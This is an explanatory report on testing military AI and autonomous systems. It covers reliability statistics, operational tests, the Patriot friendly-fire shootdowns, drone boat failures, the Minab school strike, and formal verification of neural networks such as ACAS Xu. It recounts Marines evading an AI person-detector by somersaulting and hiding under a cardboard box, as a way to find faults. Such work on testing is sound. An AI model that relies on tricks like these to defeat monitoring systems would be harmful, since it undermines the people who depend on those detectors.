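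**Recognising failure.** On a test range, testers know which vehicles are tanks because they placed the vehicles themselves. After a wartime strike, the only evidence may be a burnt wreck and conflicting reports. With language models, people may not even agree on what counts as a failure, because the definition varies with the application and the people affected (*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, 2025).

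Missed failures make the claimed reliability too high. If scorers notice only half of the drone's failures, 299 runs with no recorded failure show a reliability of 98% instead of 99%. Testers would need 598 such runs to show 99%, and they can make this correction only if they know what share of failures the scorers miss.

### Limits at very high reliability

Civil aviation often requires reliability far above 99.9%. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

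Building the system from several redundant programs does not avoid this. If each of three programs fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But testers would have to show that joint failures are that rare, which takes as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which testers could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

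They found one exception: a system that receives only one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to check on each test input, would need about 16 months of testing. A headquarters agent may not qualify even if it makes only one major recommendation a day, because testers also have to judge whether each answer is right, and for a battle plan that could take experts hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by treating reliability as a degree of belief. If assessors start with no opinion about a system and then see it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

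*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Assessors would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to show that it has an even chance of completing a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults through testing also brings diminishing returns. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold. This is probably because testers encounter the faults that cause frequent failures first, then wait longer for each of the others to appear.

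*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than people but still had some fatal crashes, they would have to cover 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

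A commercial fleet has now driven nearly the smaller distance. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about injuries, but it does not meet the standard for deaths, which requires driving the full distance with no deaths and no changes to the system. Waymo does not claim that there were no deaths, and it is adding new vehicles and a sixth-generation driving system. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars also travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

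Waymo could collect so many miles because it carries passengers on the same streets where it wants to prove its safety. An army has no peacetime service that resembles a war. Its reliability requirements may be lower, though. Littlewood and Strigini note that militaries often accept more risk from faults in their own systems in exchange for better protection from the enemy. Testers can show within a month that a drone finds tanks in 95% of searches, but they cannot show through flights alone that it wrongly reports a civilian vehicle less than once in a million times.

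### Getting more from fewer runs

**Designed experiments** vary several conditions at once in a way that lets testers separate the effect of each. Suppose the drone's testers have 80 flights and want to compare open country with woodland, day with night, and low with high flight. They could fly 20 times in a standard condition, then change one factor at a time for 20 flights each. Each comparison would then be between 20 flights and 20 others. If they instead fly ten times in each of the eight combinations, they can use every flight in all three comparisons, so each comparison is between 40 flights and 40 others.

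The saving is greatest when each factor has a similar effect regardless of the others. If darkness matters only under trees, the average difference between day and night understates the effect of darkness in woodland and overstates it elsewhere. The full plan can reveal this, but it includes only ten flights in woodland at night at each height. Ten faultless flights in one combination demonstrate a reliability of at least 74% at 95% confidence. If all 80 flights are faultless, they demonstrate at least 96% overall, but only if the eight combinations are equally common in war.

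**Bayesian methods** combine new results with earlier evidence. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes work on combining results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, live-fire tests, simulation and operational tests. Testers must decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and that choice determines how many real flights the drone needs. If they count a simulated flight as a quarter of a real one, 400 simulated flights and 199 real ones, all faultless, carry about as much weight as 299 faultless real flights.

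Zhao and colleagues developed a conservative version that requires less detailed opinions. Before the flights, assessors state only their confidence *θ* that the system has met an engineering goal stricter than the requirement. The method then assumes the least favourable case consistent with that statement. If the permitted failure rate is *p* and the goal is *ε*, confidence after *n* faultless runs is

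*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the drone must have a reliability of 99% and its makers aimed for 99.9%, so *p* is 0.01 and *ε* is 0.001.

| Confidence before the flights that the drone reached 99.9% | Faultless flights needed for 95% confidence in 99% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Confidence here is a degree of belief about the drone, so the numbers are not strictly comparable with the earlier 299, but they show how much depends on the assessors' initial opinion. For driverless cars, the same formula gives 69 million miles instead of 275 million if assessors begin 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 273 million if they begin 50% confident.

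A strong starting opinion is hard to justify. A contractor might point to its record. If all *n* of its earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successful drones would therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth, provided that it resembles the others. But confirming that each of the eight had reached 99.9% reliability would have taken thousands of flights per drone. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining evidence helps, but they expect only a modest gain at very high reliability.

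**Testing by severity** sets a separate reliability requirement for each kind of failure. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, driverless cars need 275 million faultless miles to show that they match the human death rate, but only 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The drone's testers could use flights to show that it rarely loses track of a tank, a failure that wastes time, and concentrate their pictures and simulations on objects falsely labeled as tanks, an error that could kill civilians. People must agree on the consequences of each failure in advance, but the same false label may be harmless on a training range and fatal when a tired crew is ready to fire.

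Testers may also want to use common, minor failures to predict rare, serious ones. If one near-collision in 100 became a collision, they could count near-collisions and divide by 100. But this ratio can differ between systems. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. Applying the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would therefore have predicted more than three times as many serious crashes as Waymo reported. For another system, the same method could predict too few. Zhao and colleagues similarly advise against basing safety claims on the falling rate at which human drivers take over from driverless cars.

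### What laboratory results establish

Comparing two models takes fewer assumptions than estimating the reliability of one. Testers can run an old and a new model on the same 1,000 pictures of tanks and look only at the pictures where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the old model misses 30 tanks that the new one finds, and the new one misses 10 that the old one finds. Two equally good models would split 40 disagreements at least this unevenly only about 2 times in 1,000, so the new model is probably better on pictures like these. Both models are tested with the same labelling errors and unrealistic mix of scenes, which removes some of the bias from the comparison. Their ranking may still change in new conditions, as the ranking of the landmine detectors did.

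Establishing a weakness can take even less evidence. If the model misses the same kind of half-hidden tank every time testers show it one, they have found a fault, even if the model succeeds on every other picture.

After 299 flights without a failure, testers could report with 95% confidence that this version of the drone succeeds in at least 99% of searches for the listed vehicles, without cages or nets, in daylight and over open country. That figure does not apply to other conditions, such as a search of a wood at dusk.

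## Field trials, exercises and operational tests

Engineers choose the conditions for most test flights and stay nearby. Armed forces also use three kinds of event to try new systems outdoors with ordinary soldiers, bad weather and opponents. Engineers run a field trial to find out whether a system works outdoors. Commanders hold an exercise mainly to train their forces or try out ideas, but they may include new equipment. An operational test is a designed and scored event in which typical users attempt a realistic mission.

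| | Field trial | Exercise | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual operators | Developers and test engineers | Troops, often with the developer's help | Typical troops |
| Who sets the conditions | Engineers | The commander running the exercise | Independent testers, in a plan agreed beforehand |
| A possible result for the drone | It found 7 of 8 parked tanks in rain | A company flew it for a week and wants a longer battery life | Crews hit 31 of 40 tanks and one civilian vehicle |

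News reports tend to call field trials, exercises and operational tests all "tests", but a crash means something different in each. In a field trial it gives the developers something to fix, while in an operational test it counts against the product. Exercises are the hardest to interpret. If a drone finds the whole opposing force on the first morning, the commander may ground it so that the troops still get their training, and nobody learns how it would have performed for the rest of the week.

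### Planning and scoring an operational test

Testers start with the mission, which for the drone might be to help an infantry company stop an armoured column without hitting civilian traffic. Before the event, they decide what to measure, such as tanks hit, civilian vehicles hit and the time from first sighting to a decision. They also decide how to vary the terrain, light and jamming between runs.

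The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reviews the test plans for the programmes it oversees. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office checks that each plan has enough money and will produce enough data. It also checks that the plan will use equipment like the production version, have users carry out realistic missions in the expected environment and against the expected threats, validate any simulations, and examine how the system withstands attack. In the fiscal year to September 2025, the office approved 87 test plans, often with conditions such as better coverage of arctic and tropical environments. It rejected one plan and one longer-term test strategy because they lacked the resources to validate simulations.

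In an operational test of a drone, the soldiers who fly it should have the same training as the other units that will receive it. For major programmes, US law bars the contractor's employees from taking part unless they would also operate or maintain the system in combat. Another unit plays the enemy, and every vehicle carries a satellite tracker. The crew fires simulated weapons, and software calculates which shots would have hit.

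Afterwards, testers compare the trackers' record with the labels on the crew's screen and the crew's decisions. This shows which tanks the model missed and which it found but the crew ignored. Retraining the model would not help a crew that ignores correct labels, but a better display or more practice might.

Finally, the operational test office judges the system on three qualities. The last two columns show how many systems received a fully favourable verdict, out of those the office could judge.

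| Quality | What it means for the drone | 2025 fiscal year | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A company with the drone can stop the column and spare civilian traffic | 4 of 11 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitability | Ordinary soldiers can keep it working, safely and with normal training | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivability | It withstands gunfire, jamming and cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

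These figures cover weapons of every kind and do not separate those that use AI. With so few systems, the fall in effectiveness could easily be due to chance. The low suitability scores are more relevant to the drone, because they came from unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and poor training, none of which shows up when testers run a model on labelled pictures. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office had too little data to judge at least one of the three qualities. According to the annual report, the office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems.

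### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Opponents who improvise can find weaknesses that planners did not list. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes an experiment with a system that DARPA's Squad X programme was developing to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to touch the robot carrying the system without being detected.

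In a test described by Scharre, eight Marines tried to approach a robot in the middle of a traffic circle without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, and another held the branches of a fir tree in front of him. The system detected none of the eight. Scharre attributes this to the system having learned to recognise people walking and little else. On this account, the Marines deliberately created a distribution shift, and they did so without a computer.

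If the eight attempts had been independent, testers could be 95% confident that the system would detect fewer than a third of Marines who used such tricks. Some of the Marines moved in pairs, so the attempts were not all independent and the evidence is weaker. Neither published account includes the detection rate that day for Marines who approached without using tricks. That rate would help show how much of the failure came from the tricks.

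In *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), DARPA told Business Insider that the system was an early prototype. DARPA said the team's detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. Scharre also cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. The game was still a cheap, fast way to find faults, and a programme could repeat it with every new version.

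Troops who tried two other Squad X systems wanted an interface that they could learn in an hour or less, with every action at most two screen taps away (DARPA, 2019). A Marine adviser to the programme said that early feedback helps prevent a product from going unused or being misused.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot's computer classified targets using rules that engineers had written, not machine learning, but its crews supervised it much as a crew would supervise the drone. The system needs an operator's permission to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

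On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors, among them:

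- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.
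- The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the transponder's failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British list is more useful to a tester because a test could vary most of its items.

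Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recounts that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. The standby procedure had created a new way to fail, and there had been little time to test it.

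Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Even a low error rate therefore mattered, as it did for the drone looking for rare tanks among civilian traffic. Two of the 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft.

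An operational test would have been very unlikely to reproduce the shootings. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions. At two wrongful shots per million sightings, a test with 1,000 friendly passes would have a 99.8% chance of producing none. Exercises and tests had, however, exposed the weaknesses behind the shootings, and the failure was in acting on the results. The Board noted that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley adds that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests before the war.

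The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as expected.

### Testing the crew and the machine together

Testers need to measure under-trust as well as over-trust, because crews can also ignore a system that is right. Suppose the drone shows a crew 200 labels, of which 20 are wrong. One crew accepts all 180 correct labels and 18 of the wrong ones. Another rejects 18 of the wrong labels but also 90 of the correct ones. If testers counted only the errors caught, they would prefer the second crew, even though it rejected half of the correct labels.

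Testers can plant the wrong labels, just as they can plant bad proposals for officers who supervise a headquarters agent, but it is hard to decide how often. A crew that sees twenty objects mislabelled as tanks in a day soon expects them, and stays more alert than it would in a war where the model makes one mistake a week. After the Patriot shootings, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Testing for that vigilance requires a crew to work a long, dull shift with a single planted error at an unpredictable moment, so each shift yields only one result.

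Training affects the outcome as much as the display does. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew cannot tell when to intervene. He is also no longer sure what training would be adequate, since people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. If he is right, some systems will fail a test of supervision no matter how long their crews train, and the army will have to change what the machine may do on its own.

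DOT&E also wants better measurements of workload, fatigue and frustration, for which surveys are often the only method. Surveys complement planted errors but cannot replace them, because a crew that trusts the drone completely will probably report low workload and little frustration.

### Drone boats and drones in 2025 and 2026

Several American trials of uncrewed boats went wrong in 2025. In May, the US Navy was launching 30 boats that ran on software from Anduril, a defence technology company, when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* cites The Wall Street Journal for this account. The newspaper had seen a follow-up report in which Navy personnel said the company's representatives had misguided them. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping may well be the right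 response for one boat with bad inputs, but 30 stopped boats became a hazard to other vessels, and testing a single boat could not have revealed that.

Reuters described two further accidents in August 2025. In one, an uncrewed vessel made by BlackSea suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat that was towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water, but was rescued and declined medical help. A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled off California, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Those two boats were made by BlackSea and its rival Saronic. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

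Such faults arise from how products work together, so a combined system can fail even if each supplier's product passes its own tests. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two of the news agency's sources. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

Both makers' boats have since done better. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports a rescue by a Saronic vessel. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed the first live-fire exercise for BlackSea's type of boat. One success each proves that the boats can perform these tasks, but it doesn't prove that the suppliers have fixed the earlier faults.

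In October 2025 the German company Stark tested its Virtus strike drone before British forces at Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya and before German forces in Germany. It missed on all four attempts, according to The Spectator Australia. One drone lost control and crashed in woodland, and another's battery caught fire. Stark replied that it had crashed its drones a hundred times and that this was how it developed them. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* also discusses this defence.

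The defence is reasonable for a field trial, where a crash that exposes a bad battery is useful. It is less convincing when a customer is evaluating the product, and Germany was considering a contract worth up to €2.86 billion. But four attempts are too few to rank suppliers. Helsing, a competitor, completed its demonstrations in Kenya, but in combat in Ukraine its drones hit their targets in five of 14 attempts, according to Politico figures cited by The Jerusalem Post. If the two companies' drones were equally accurate and the five hits fell at random among the 18 attempts, there would still be a 23% chance that Virtus got none of them. The two sets of attempts also took place in quite different conditions.

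Soldiers from a Scottish battalion flew Helsing's drones for 18 days at Haraka Storm without direct help from the company, according to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*. That is closer to an operational test than a demonstration by the maker's own pilots would be, although the account comes from a Helsing employee.

Outsiders can seldom calculate a failure rate from these stories, because journalists hear mostly about crashes and companies advertise their successes. In November 2025, Anduril's Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it over a Florida base. A second one crashed soon afterwards, as OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports from an Air Force test summary. Anduril told Reuters that such failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may be true, but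 to check it a buyer would need the full list of tests, with the conditions and software version for each.

### Limits of operational tests

In 2025, the operational test office judged the testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included equipment that differed from the version going to troops, too little data, and ranges or instruments that could not support realistic operations. The office accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible".

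Safety rules prevent testing under some of the most informative conditions. Testers cannot usually fly an armed drone over real traffic, and strong jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones for miles around. The office reports that tests of non-physical threats cover cyberattack more often than electronic attack, which leaves a gap for drones that depend on radio and satellite signals. CNAS recommends adapting safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash does not kill a crew. This is reasonable on an empty range, but people also work close to uncrewed vehicles, as the capsized support boat shows.

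Opponents on a range usually follow a script so that testers can repeat the same conditions and compare results. However, scripted opponents will not try unexpected tricks, such as hiding under a cardboard box. When opponents improvise, every run is different, and testers cannot easily tell whether a new version of the system did better or just faced an easier trick. A sensible programme uses scripted runs to estimate how often the system succeeds and improvised runs to look for ways of beating it.

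Cost limits the number of test runs. A strike drone is destroyed when it hits its target, and an American drone boat can cost a few million dollars, so a programme can afford few collisions. An operational test will rarely reach the 299 faultless runs needed to show 99% reliability.

Secrecy limits who can learn from the results. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot study, and the military took more than 20 months to release its investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit a published weakness. But it also makes it easier for a known fault to go uncorrected, as happened with the friend-or-foe system.

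### Combat as a test

In war, systems face a real enemy and real jamming, and their crews are tired and afraid, conditions that a test range cannot reproduce. The operational test office plans to use data from early versions of systems in service alongside its own tests. But combat data is harder to interpret than data from a designed test, because crews choose targets they expect to hit, both sides change their methods within weeks, and often nobody can return to check what a weapon struck. When a Helsing drone misses in Ukraine, the cause could be the model, a jammer, the wind or the operator.

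Combat results for one system can also be used to justify buying a different one. American officials cite the impact of Ukraine's sea drones, which have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, as a reason to buy autonomous swarms. Most of the Ukrainian boats are remotely controlled, so their record is poor evidence about boats that steer themselves.

Success in war can make a system more dangerous. Patriot batteries first engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. According to Hawley, the Army's pride in the results turned into complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training, and still had both problems when it entered the 2003 war.

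Maven's use against Iran in 2026 raises the same difficulties on a larger scale. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This figure measures speed, but to judge accuracy, testers would need to know how many of the targets the system had identified correctly, how many bad targets officers rejected, and how well a staff would have done without the software.

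On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, including at least 123 children. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation and says the officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline overstates this evidence, because AI was only one of the causes the officials gave and the Pentagon had not endorsed their account.

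Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Palantir, which makes the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

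The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as reported by Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had published none by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

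The officials and the company could both be right. Software that ranks sites from an out-of-date database can work exactly as specified and still recommend a school, in which case it passes verification but fails validation. The officers could still have relied too much on the software even if a human made the final decision, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision.

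Testers could look for this failure without a war, in a staff trial like the one for the brigade agent. They would give the staff a database with a planted error, a few sites that had changed use since the last picture, and count how many of those sites the staff approved for attack. They would have to run the trial at the pace of the Iran campaign, because officers who check ten sites carefully may not check a thousand.

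## Formal verification and run-time safety limits

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. It works on small neural networks, conventional software, and simple monitors that override a complex controller before it does harm.

A proof needs a model of the system, a set of inputs and a property to prove. Suppose engineers want to show that a drone's learned steering never commands a descent close to the ground. The model is the exact arithmetic of the steering network, with its parameters frozen. The inputs could be every combination of height below 100 metres and speed up to 40 metres per second. The property has to be a formula, such as "commanded descent rate ≤ 0".

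Verification software then finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the property), or runs out of time without an answer. Testers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to take a proof on trust unless the software also writes out the steps.

### A small proof by hand

Many networks use a simple operation called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

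*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The property to prove is that *y* is never negative. A tester could try a million pairs of inputs without finding a negative output, but that would leave infinitely many pairs untried.

The simplest method calculates the range of each part. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second ReLU from the first puts *y* between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range includes negative numbers, so the property remains undecided.

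The range is too wide because the method lets both terms take their worst values at once. For *y* to be −1, *x*₁ + *x*₂ would have to be 0 while *x*₁ − *x*₂ was 1, and no pair of inputs does that. A better method keeps track of how each term depends on the inputs. The sum is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. For the other term, a straight line gives an upper limit: if *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1) ÷ 2. Therefore

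*y* ≥ *x*₁ + *x*₂ − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1) ÷ 2 = ½*x*₁ + 1½*x*₂ − ½.

The right-hand side is never below −½. This is closer, but still not enough. Splitting the inputs into two cases settles the question:

- If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the difference is not negative and its ReLU changes nothing. Then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.
- If *x*₁ is below *x*₂, the difference is negative and its ReLU is 0. Then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at least 0.

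Every pair of inputs falls into one of these cases, so *y* is never negative. If the property had been "*y* is never above 1.5", the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, since *y* is 2 when both inputs are 1.

### Constraint solving and bound propagation

A constraint solver treats the network's arithmetic as a set of equations, adds the opposite of the property (here, "*y* is below 0") and searches for inputs that satisfy everything at once. If none exist, the property holds. Once the solver has set each ReLU to either pass its input or output zero, the equations are linear and a computer can solve them quickly. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

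*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that can avoid most of this work. It starts with a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs the broken ones, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. After splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often determine the state of all the others. The saving is not guaranteed, since the paper also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

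Bound propagation passes ranges or straight-line limits forwards through the network, one layer at a time. It is fast and runs well on graphics processors, but the limits get looser with each layer. The software therefore splits the problem wherever the limits are too loose and recalculates them for each part, a procedure called branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the winning verifier combined these two techniques (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

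### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research developed around ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system that gives uncrewed aircraft turn advice. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks, together under 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

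In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of an early prototype.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
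| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", it advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the one network checked |
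| Four other properties, each for one network | Proved |

The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours of computing. By 2026, the annual competition allowed verifiers 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The single counterexample in the fifth row was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

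Another weakness of the proofs was that the solver rounded its numbers, as ordinary software does, because exact arithmetic would have been too slow. Katz and colleagues checked that the accumulated error stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single run of a network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of runs, with the aircraft moving between them. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, so any failure would be due to the system itself.

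They divided all possible near-collisions (two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same height) into about 1.27 million groups. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, to find which earlier positions could lead to each group. To keep the task manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. If they reached an ordinary starting position, they replayed that encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

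The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed the near-collisions. In one encounter, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind when the system turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version of the networks was safe for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, but it would apply if developers built the rounding into the aircraft's software.

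Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding the faults. For aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near-collisions on average. For aircraft at converging heights, most batches of 1.5 million contained none. In 150 million same-height simulations, no near-collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. An air force that relied on the simulations might have concluded that its faster aircraft were safe.

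Other researchers have extended the guarantee to encounters of unlimited length. Engineers first prove that an aircraft stays safe as long as all advice falls within certain limits, then check that the network's advice never goes outside them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies such a method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. It found a case in which a network advised an aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then unsafely advised it to descend at that rate.

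Developers can also correct a network's errors one by one. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran simplified collision-avoidance networks on every entry in the original table and stored the correct advice wherever a network got it wrong. The combined system checks this short list of corrections before it uses the network. The networks needed to be right for only about 97% of entries, and the combined system matched the table on every entry. This guarantee does not cover situations that fall between entries. The full ACAS tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this experiment.

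### Network sizes in 2025 and 2026

The networks in the 2025 and 2026 competitions ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over a range of distances, angles and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of one picture stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
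| Image classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label of one picture stays the same under small changes |
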